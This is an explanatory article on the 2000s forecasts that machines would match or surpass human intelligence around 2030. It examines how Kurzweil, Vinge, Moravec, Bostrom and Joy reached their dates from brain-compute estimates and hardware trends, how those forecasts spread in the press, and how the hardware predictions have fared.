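# When machines would match human intelligence: the 2030 forecasts of the 2000s and how they have aged

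## What did "matching human intelligence" mean in these forecasts?

A machine that can do everything people do with their minds, about as well as a person, is now usually called human-level artificial intelligence (AI). People in and around the field have tried to predict when it would arrive since the field's first years. In the 2000s the best-known forecasts clustered near 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had written in 1993 that he expected an intelligence greater than ours by 2030. Most researchers surveyed in the 2000s gave later dates.

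Kurzweil forecast a machine that could pass for human in a typed conversation, while Vinge forecast one more intelligent than humans. A program could achieve the first without the second, so each forecast has to be judged by the event its author meant and how firmly he committed to the year.

### Four events under one name

Writers of the period often treated four milestones as one: a computer as fast as a brain, a machine that passes the Turing test, a machine that does all human mental work, and a machine far more intelligent than people.

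Hardware seemed the easiest part to put a date on, because computing had been getting cheaper at a steady rate for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. "Moore's law" has since become a loose name for the falling price of computing in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of 95 dated forecasts, classes it as a highly successful "non-causal model", meaning that it describes a trend without explaining the causes. Anyone who knows how many operations per second a brain performs can extend the trend to find the year in which a computer will match it.

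Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain varied widely. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines. Some participants thought the largest computers of the time were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of ten billion. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Such hardware would still need software, and Vinge thought that writing it would involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain.

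The Turing test comes from a guessing game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In the version most people now have in mind, a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person. The judge can't see or hear either of them and may raise any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and pauses for half a minute before getting an addition wrong by a hundred.

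Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to a machine that thought very differently from us, but replied that this would not be a problem for a machine that could play it well. Passing is therefore better evidence of intelligence than failing is of its absence. The strength of the evidence depends on who the judges are and how long they have, and the term "Turing test" doesn't specify either.

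Many forecasters wanted a broader standard than conversation, because a machine that converses well may still be unable to do a job. Armstrong and Sotala use "AI" for a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's, and remark that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would be the clearer modern term. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* tentatively traces that phrase to Mark Gubrud's 1997 discussion of automated military production. A separate name was useful because most work called AI by then aimed at single tasks, but it did not make the standard precise. Forecasters might still differ on whether the machine had to match an average adult or an expert in every trade, and they disagreed on whether manual work counted as well as thinking.

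Superintelligence goes further still. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s, defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had already described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper, by the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, also contains the argument that led later writers to treat the last two events as almost the same event. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary ability, twice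 the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Turing had already made a similar prediction in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip us, as quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

A forecaster who accepts this argument can use the same date for human-level AI and superintelligence, while one who doubts it needs two dates, perhaps decades apart. Bostrom left the question open in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), describing both an explosion that takes weeks or hours and a slower transition with many participants.

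Vinge used "singularity" for the point after which minds greater than ours drive change and our models of the future stop working. He borrowed the term from the mathematician John von Neumann, who, he thought, had meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge listed several ways to get there. A computer might become superhuman by itself, but so might a large network together with its users, people joined closely enough to their machines, or people whose intellect biologists had improved. As he worded it, the singularity could arrive without any human-level AI. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* presents it as one of several scenarios, the one in which hardware keeps growing exponentially for long enough.

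### Deadlines, windows and 50% years

Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil as predicting that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", and they use this as their example of a forecast that one can check without rewording. The date is a deadline, so the forecast is right if a computer passes at any time before the end of 2029. As of October 2026, that deadline is still ahead. Armstrong and Sotala are slightly too confident that the forecast can be checked, because the result depends on the rules of the test. A computer could pass after five minutes with a casual judge but fail after hours with a suspicious one.

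Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." A superhuman intelligence in 2003 would have counted against this forecast, just as its absence in 2031 will. None appeared before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. He chose calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge did not give a probability, however. "Surprised" might mean that he gave the years outside his range one chance in five or one in fifty, and a miss would be far more damaging to the forecast in the second case.

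Surveys usually ask for a 50% year, the year by which the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. No single outcome can refute such an answer. Suppose someone's 50% year is 2050 and machines match human intelligence in 2035. How much this counts against the forecast depends on how she had spread the first half of her probability over the years up to 2050. Survey designers can learn about the spread by also asking for a 10% and a 90% year. One can also test a large set of 50% years for unrelated events by counting how many of the events happen before their 50% years, which should be about half if the forecasts are well calibrated.

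These forms do not convert neatly into one another. To compare their 95 forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala gave each one a single "median AI" date. Comparing so many forecasts requires some simplification like this, but it loses information. Someone who is nearly certain that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029 must think it more likely than not by some earlier year, so their deadline and their 50% year are different dates.

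### The forecasts that had already failed

People who named a year in the 2000s did so after half a century of missed forecasts. Turing's was the most exact. He believed that in about fifty years a computer could play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. He was therefore predicting a machine that would fool people about three times in ten, whereas a machine equal to a human player would fool them half the time. Retellings tend to overstate this. Armstrong and Sotala give the forecast in one place as a 30% pass rate by 2000 and in another as an AI passing the test by 2000, while *Timeline of AI timelines* describes Turing as predicting answers that nobody could distinguish from a person's.

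Even the modest version failed, although its hardware condition was met, and this matters for the forecasts that came later. Turing had specified a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or some 125 megabytes, when the Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 binary digits. By 2000 the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held many times his figure, but no program could play the game to his standard. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which is much harder to score.

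Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." The forecast failed, though sources differ on its deadline. Writers usually cite it to Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), which makes the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. The bibliography in *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* lists the 1965 book as another title for a work from the early 1960s, which probably explains the difference.

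Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face service. The doubt seems only partly justified. Comparative advantage is about who does what most profitably, so people can keep their jobs even when machines could do everything they do. The passage therefore doesn't narrow Simon's sweeping claim about what machines would be technically able to do. His prediction in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years is easier to judge. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

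Good revised his forecast several times. By Muehlhauser's account, he guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 for the explosion. In his 1965 paper he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he had settled on about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved back fifteen years between 1959 and 1970, though the event he was dating also changed somewhat. All of these dates passed without such a machine, but the 1965 forecast gave only a probability and so allowed for that outcome. Good's prediction about the design was more accurate. He expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems of the 2020s are artificial neural networks, though they run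 as software on conventional chips.

The evidence for some of the most quoted failed predictions is weaker. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But the prediction attributed to him of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is believable because the article is unreliable. Alan Turing, for example, appears in it as "Ronald". Many computer scientists were also more cautious than Simon and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it was more than fifty years away.

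In Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, most researchers had realised by the early to mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be, and few experts after that discussed it as something for the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three were based on extrapolating computer power to the level of a brain.

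### What AI could do between 2000 and 2009

The programs of the 2000s gave little direct support for a date near 2030. Some were very good, but each at only one thing. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered about seven of the 142 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. That was fast progress, but the desert track had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. In 2006 the chess program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. At the board game Go, which has far more possible moves, programs still lost to professionals unless they received a large handicap.

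Machines were weaker at conversation. At the 2008 Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the Turing test, three of twelve judges mistook the winning program, Elbot, for a human in five-minute chats. That 25% was still below the rate Turing had expected a machine to reach by about 2000.

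## Who predicted human-level machines by about 2030?

Most of the well-known forecasts near 2030 came from five people: Kurzweil, Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Only Kurzweil firmly predicted human-level AI by about that year. Vinge predicted an intelligence greater than ours. Moravec expected a cheap computer to have the power of a brain by about 2030, but did not expect a robot with a human mind until about 2040. Bostrom thought superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not, and Joy predicted when computers would be powerful enough to make intelligent robots possible.

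### Machines that equal people or surpass them

Kurzweil argued for his Turing-test deadline in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He put the forecast more broadly in a question-and-answer piece for the book's website, saying that we would have both the hardware and the software to recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He also said that machines would match the "range and subtlety" of human intelligence within a quarter century, which is by 2030 if counted from 2005.

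Kurzweil expected the hardware to come first, with $1,000 buying as much computing power as a human brain has by 2020. Meanwhile, brain scanners, whose resolution he believed was doubling roughly every year, would let researchers work out how each region of the brain processes information. By the mid-2020s they would have working models of the whole brain. Engineers would then add the brain's methods, such as its way of recognising patterns, to existing AI techniques, rather than simply copy a brain into a computer.

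He gave no probability for any of this. He defended his confidence by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict very well how the whole gas will behave. Similarly, he argued, we can't foresee which company or project will succeed, but we can foresee the overall capability of information technology. The comparison suits the price of computing, which reflects the efforts of many firms. It suits the software less well, because reproducing the brain's abilities might depend on a few discoveries, which would be hard to predict, like the paths of single molecules.

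Kurzweil expected the singularity itself later, in 2045. He thought the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, judges in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he reached the 2045 date largely by extending the hardware trend and guessing how much computing it would take to disrupt society. The book's structure fits this judgement, since the section "Setting a Date for the Singularity" is in the chapter on computing capacity.

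Kurzweil's wording varied from one publication to another. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that machines would show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills, including physical movement, within a quarter of a century, which would be 2033 counting from publication. For 2029 he made the weaker claim that people would have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence. If a program in 2029 could converse like a person but couldn't control a robot well enough to cook a meal, Kurzweil would have met his Turing-test deadline, but his fuller claim would not be due until about 2033.

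He bet money on that date in 2002. About five years before the deadline, he told the radio programme Science Friday that he saw no reason to change it, though he thought a machine would probably pass sooner.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence, a bolder claim than human-level machines. He first said it would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023, but it is fairer to judge him by his more specific window of 2005 to 2030. He based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware, on which three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended.

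Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, republished the essay with comments he had written in 2003. He still thought the window reasonable, but he had come to believe that he had left out the strongest argument against his view, that people might never learn to organise so much hardware into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so decades of exponential growth in computing would produce only linear progress in software, with no runaway.

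Vinge therefore took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never come. He could still expect to be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030, but only if he thought failure fairly unlikely. In 2003 he also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. A soft takeoff would make his forecast harder to judge than a hard one, because it could be under way in 2030 while people still disagreed about whether the singularity had happened.

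### Computers with enough power

Moravec, who worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University, based his dates on how much computing a machine would need to do what a nervous system does. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reviews thirty years of his estimates. In 1974 he thought that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build such a computer in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo project for AI, but he thought that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce the machine in about twenty years.

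In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to ten trillion operations and estimated that a $10,000 computer would meet it in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 100 trillion. Prices had begun to fall faster by then, so he concluded that a $1,000 personal computer would reach that figure by about 2030.

His date had moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. This was partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold, but more because he had changed the budget. He had first assumed a machine costing billions of dollars, and later one costing $1,000, less than a millionth as much. Nobody paid for the early machines, so their dates were never properly tested. The 2030 date requires no special project, only that prices keep falling.

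In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), Moravec predicted that an ordinary computer would match the brain in another 20 or 30 years, and that "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" would follow by 2040. The subtitle gives 2050 as the date by which robots would start to rival human intelligence, but Moravec wrote that they would surpass it "well before 2050". Editors often write subtitles, so 2040 is probably the better guide to what he thought.

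He expected robots to retrace the evolution of human intelligence about ten million times faster than nature had. The first generation would have minds like a lizard's and do simple chores such as vacuuming and taking out the rubbish, perhaps by 2010. The second, comparable to mice, would learn from success and failure. The third, comparable to monkeys, would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them, and the fourth would be able to reason like people. Nobody was selling a household robot as versatile as the first generation in 2010, so the first step was late.

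Joy gave his date in a *Wired* essay warning about the risks of future technology. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that destructive self-replication worried him most. The danger depended on how powerful computers would become, and Joy wrote that by 2030 we would probably be able to build machines in quantity that were "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today" (quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*). He gave the year as 2029 in *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, the shorter remarks that he expanded for *Wired*.

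The millionfold increase follows from Moore's law. A million is about twenty doublings, and twenty doublings in thirty years means one every eighteen months, a rate often cited for the law at the time. Joy believed the trend could last that long because researchers were making rapid progress in molecular electronics, in which single atoms and molecules replace ordinary transistors.

Joy did connect this computing power with intelligent machines. In a letter that *Wired* printed that July, Jim Davies, then a graduate student in intelligent systems, took him to be saying that it would make smart robots possible by 2030 (Davies 2000, *Letters to the Editor*). Davies objected that much of the leading research did not even use the full power of existing computers. He thought researchers lacked an understanding of how intelligence works more than they lacked computing speed. A claim about what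 will be possible is also hard to prove wrong. If there are no smart robots in 2030, a defender of Joy can reply that the computers were powerful enough but nobody had written the software.

### Bostrom's case for 2033

In the abstract of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom offered "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He explained in a postscript of March 2008 that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50%, so his 50% year, if he had one, was later than 2033.

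Bostrom's case combined a hardware estimate with a guess about neuroscience. He expected the best supercomputers to match the brain between 2004 and 2024, depending mainly on how much of the brain's detail a program had to reproduce. Leading AI laboratories would have machines of that power within another ten years. For the software, he relied on people learning the brain's basic principles well enough to put them into a computer. He made "a wild guess" that this would take about fifteen years, which meant by 2012. He thought superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, partly for the reason Good had given.

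He didn't explain how he got from these estimates to the first third of the century. But the slowest hardware path ends in 2034, with a supercomputer in 2024 and laboratory access ten years later, so his forecast allowed for late hardware. The date would still slip if the software proved much harder than he guessed. By the 2008 postscript, the fastest supercomputer had already passed his lower estimate for the brain, and he had seen no major breakthrough in general AI.

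### Different events, shared roots

The table separates what each forecaster expected by about 2030 from the date, if any, that he gave for human-level AI.

| Forecaster | Expected by about 2030 | Date for human-level AI | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 2029 to 2033, depending on the wording | Cheaper computing and study of the brain |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, between 2005 and 2030 | No separate date | Steady progress in hardware |
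| Moravec | A $1,000 computer with the power of a brain | 2040, in a mobile robot | Falling price of computing |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence by 2033, at a probability below 50% | No separate date | Hardware trend and neuroscience |
| Joy | Computers a million times as powerful as a PC of 2000 | Smart robots "possible" by 2030, in Davies's paraphrase | Moore's law, extended by molecular electronics |

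These forecasters did not work independently. Vinge reported that most of the experts at the 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec about when hardware would match the brain. Bostrom took his lower figure for the brain's computing power from Moravec's study of the retina. Kurzweil preferred a figure a hundred times higher than Moravec's, but he thanked Moravec as an expert reader of his book. If Moravec had badly misjudged the brain's computing power, several of the dates would have been wrong for the same reason. Their rough agreement on 2030 is therefore weaker evidence than five independent calculations would have been.

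### How one man's forecast became a headline

Kurzweil's date reached a mass audience in February 2008, when he spoke at the Boston meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Get ready for a scary new world of life-enriching robot implants* (2008), by a newspaper correspondent at the meeting, reported that AI would match the human intellect "within a couple of decades". The BBC ran a story on Saturday 16 February under the headline "Machines 'to match man by 2029'". According to TechRadar's *Humans replaced by robots by 2029*, the BBC story centred on Kurzweil's views, and nearly a hundred other websites had followed it by Monday.

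Ubergizmo's *Machines to Match Humans by 2029?* (2008) repeated a sentence from the BBC in which Kurzweil said "I've made the case" for human-level AI by 2029, including emotional intelligence. He had already made that case in his book three years earlier. Ubergizmo's writer was unconvinced, arguing that computers were not even "squid-smart" and that nobody knew how human intelligence worked.

The story spread within hours. Newser's *A.I. Will Match Human Brain in 20 Years* (2008) summarised it early on Saturday evening and credited both Kurzweil and the BBC. Readers were joking about it under Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence at Human Level by 2029?* (2008) before half past ten that night.

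Some of the copies changed the forecast. The news agency UPI (2008) reported in *Expert* that computers would have the same intellectual capacity as humans by 2020, but it quoted Kurzweil as saying that new kinds of chip would provide the hardware for human-level AI "by the 2020s". UPI had apparently turned a decade into a single year, and a forecast about hardware into one about intelligence. TechRadar went further, writing in its headline that robots would replace people rather than match them, though its writer asked whether the story was true.

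The forecaster's standing grew as well. By 21 February the story had become an English lesson, Breaking News English's *Computers 'to match man by 2029'* (2008), which attributed the prediction to "a leading US scientist". Several reports noted that the US National Academy of Engineering had picked Kurzweil as one of 18 influential thinkers, among them the Google founder Larry Page and the geneticist Craig Venter. According to iTnews' *Machines to match human brain by 2029*, their task was to identify the century's great technological challenges. The academy had not asked them when machines would match people. The date was Kurzweil's own, but a hurried reader could have taken it for the panel's view. UPI wrongly reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had chosen the 18.

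More than 800 people attended the fourth annual Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. In its report on the event, Forbes (2009) wrote that Kurzweil predicted machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029, while others expected this to take another 40 to 100 years.

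## How did they get from computer speed to a date, and did the computers arrive on time?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all predicted when the hardware would arrive by extending the trend in computing power until it reached the level they thought was needed to do the brain's work. Their estimates of that level were the least certain part, because nobody knows how to measure a brain's computing power directly, but they turned out to affect the dates less than the pace at which computers improved.

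### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started his calculation from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It was one of the few parts of the nervous system that scientists understood well, and he knew from building robot vision systems how much computing a similar job took.

The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre covers a small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. Moravec counted this as a million detections, which the retina repeats about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one detection, which gives:

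1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

Engineers often rated computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and on that scale the retina came to 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second.

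The last step is the shakiest, because Moravec could have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. His paper lists about 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 1 million MIPS. He had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s, but later explained that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle also scaled up from the retina and, allowing for uncertainty in the cell counts, estimated 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called his own step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

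Moravec also assumed that a program could leave out most of what neurons do. His 10^14 instructions a second, divided among 100 billion neurons, is only 1,000 a second for each, and he accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to equal Deep Blue's speed. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and he took the close match as support for his estimate.

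This check is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Moravec had put the brain at 10^13, Kasparov would have needed an efficiency of about a third, and at 10^16 about one in 3,000. Either might have seemed plausible, because the brain didn't evolve to play chess. The result also depends on how good the program is. Deep Fritz, which beat Kramnik in 2006, ran on a PC and examined only about eight million positions a second. By Moravec's reckoning that is about 130,000 MIPS, so the same check would have put a champion's efficiency at about one in 800.

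### Why other estimates were higher

Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure and calculated an upper one from the number of signals in the brain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* assumes 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections (synapses) each, 100 signals a second along each connection, and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. The thousandfold gap between the two figures depends on how much of the brain's activity is redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so simulating every neuron separately might take a lot of unnecessary computation. Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much above 10^17 but might be far below it.

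Kurzweil collected estimates that, like Moravec's, started from one part of the brain. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built programs that reproduce how the brain locates sounds, and scaling up from these gave about 10^14 calculations a second. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum gave about 10^15. Kurzweil then chose 10^16 to be safe. He accepted that reproducing the behaviour of every connection in detail would take more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he put this at 10^19, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal. By 2008, according to his Scientific American article, he had doubled the 10^16 figure to 2 × 10^16.

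Copying a brain in biological detail would take far more computing. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, reports that in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 operations a second for a network of simplified neurons, 10^22 for one that included the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that included their chemistry. Moravec was estimating the computing needed to do the brain's work, which a machine might do without resembling a brain.

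Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough later attempt at Moravec's question, consulting more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he found 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He stressed that the science was far from settled.

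He explained his main method in a shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Like Bostrom, he counted signals, but he thought the average neuron fired between once every ten seconds and once a second, far less than Bostrom's 100 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, the range is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

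Carlsmith also re-examined the retina and found that Moravec had left out much of what it does, such as anticipating where a moving object is going and adapting to changes in lighting. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use about 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's 1,000 MIPS. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations a second. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight, because the networks may use far more computing than the task requires and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Moravec's final figure therefore remains within the plausible range, though his account of the retina looks too simple.

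### How the calculation worked

The number of years to wait follows from a simple rule:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(computing needed ÷ computing available)

When Moravec wrote for Scientific American in December 1999, high-end desktop computers had reached 1,000 MIPS. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, which is 100,000 times as much, or 16.6 doublings (log2 of 100,000). If computing power doubles every 12 months, a desktop computer matches the brain in about 2016. With a doubling time of 18 months the year is 2024, and with 24 months it is 2032.

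The table repeats the sum for larger estimates of the brain, in operations a second.

| Doubling time | Brain needs 10^14 | Brain needs 10^15 | Brain needs 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2032 | 2039 | 2046 |

These dates are slightly early for a $1,000 machine, because a high-end desktop cost more than that. Apple's new iBook laptop cost $1,600 and ran at a little over 500 MIPS, or about 300 MIPS per $1,000. Starting from that figure makes the dates two to three and a half years later.

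Bostrom applied the same rule to the world's best supercomputers, which in December 1997 could do 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Six doublings would take them to 10^14 and sixteen to 10^17. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months and some rounding, he got 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one.

A large mistake about the brain changes the forecast date relatively little. If matching the brain takes 100 times as much computing as the forecaster thought, computers need only 6.6 more doublings, which take ten years at 18 months each. The forecasters found this reassuring. Bostrom remarked that raising his upper estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. Kurzweil argued that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and being wrong by a factor of a billion would delay it by about 21.

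This made the dates look more certain than they were. The logarithm shrinks errors in the brain estimate but not errors in the doubling time. Someone who assumes 12 months when the true figure is 24 will expect the machine in half the time it will actually take. Slower progress also makes the brain estimate matter more. With a doubling time of two and a half years, a hundredfold error shifts the date by more than 16 years instead of ten. Even if the hardware date were nearly right, we would not know how long the software will take.

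The forecasters disagreed about the doubling time, and some of them changed their minds. Moravec reported in 1998 that computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he suspected that the pace would quicken further. A decade later he was less optimistic and wrote, as Grace points out, that the fall in costs had slowed since 1990. He put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, which is 13.3 doublings short of 100 million, and gave ordinary computers another 20 or 30 years to close the gap, which implies a doubling time of 18 to 27 months.

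Kurzweil expected the opposite. In his formula the growth rate increases over time, so the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. That is why he thought a thousandfold error would delay the date by only eight years. Bostrom was more cautious and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. However, the later part of his range for when the hardware would arrive, which ran to 2024, depended on the trend continuing well past 2012.

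The choice of budget mattered just as much. Moravec thought that by 2008 the largest supercomputers would have more than enough power to match a brain, but he didn't expect anyone to use them for that. He asked why anyone would spend $20 million on one artificial person when there were already millions of inexpensive real ones. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace could not see why the price had to fall so far. She estimated that a computer able to replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million over three years. Accepting that price makes Moravec's date more than a decade earlier, without any change in the technology.

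Kurzweil claimed that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by about 2020. His charts of past computers put the date at 2025, and the formula in his appendix gives 2023. He got to 2020 by also assuming that specialised chips could do repetitive calculations up to a thousand times more cheaply, and that people could borrow idle computers on the internet. These assumptions made his date more speculative than the trend he used to defend it.

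### Did the computers arrive?

Grace compared the forecasts with actual prices in 2015, when about two-thirds of the time to 2025 had passed. By her reading, Moravec's graph implied that a billion arithmetic operations a second would cost about $1 by then, and AI Impacts had found a price of about $3. Computing power per dollar was therefore less than two doublings behind his forecast. The next table gives the position at the end of 2025.

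| Forecast | Operations a second | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's lower figure, in the best supercomputer | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Reached in 2005 |
| Kurzweil's figure, in the best supercomputer | 10^16 | Early 2010s | Reached in 2011 |
| Bostrom's upper figure, in the best supercomputer | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Reached by 2020 |
| Moravec's figure, in a home computer | 10^14 | 2020s | Reached between 2020 and 2025, using 16-bit numbers |
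| Kurzweil's figure, for $1,000 | 10^16 | About 2020 | Still about 100 times short at the end of 2025 |

The supercomputers arrived on time, partly because budgets grew. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011, and Japan's Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 by 2020. Fugaku cost about $1 billion, including the development of its technology, while the American government's leading machine of the late 1990s cost $94 million. Bostrom had written in 2000 that the relevant measure was what a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy. At Fugaku's price, $100 million bought about 4 × 10^16 operations a second in 2020. That was still a little over one doubling short of his upper figure, but his forecast allowed until 2024 to reach it.

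Moravec's home computer is harder to judge, because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it calculates. A 32-bit number has 32 binary digits, and a 16-bit number has half as many and is less exact. Our World in Data, in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), charts the speed of graphics processors (GPUs) on 32-bit numbers, but notes that people training modern AI systems typically use shorter ones, which the chips handle faster. GPUs were first made to draw the pictures in video games, but they also suit artificial neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once.

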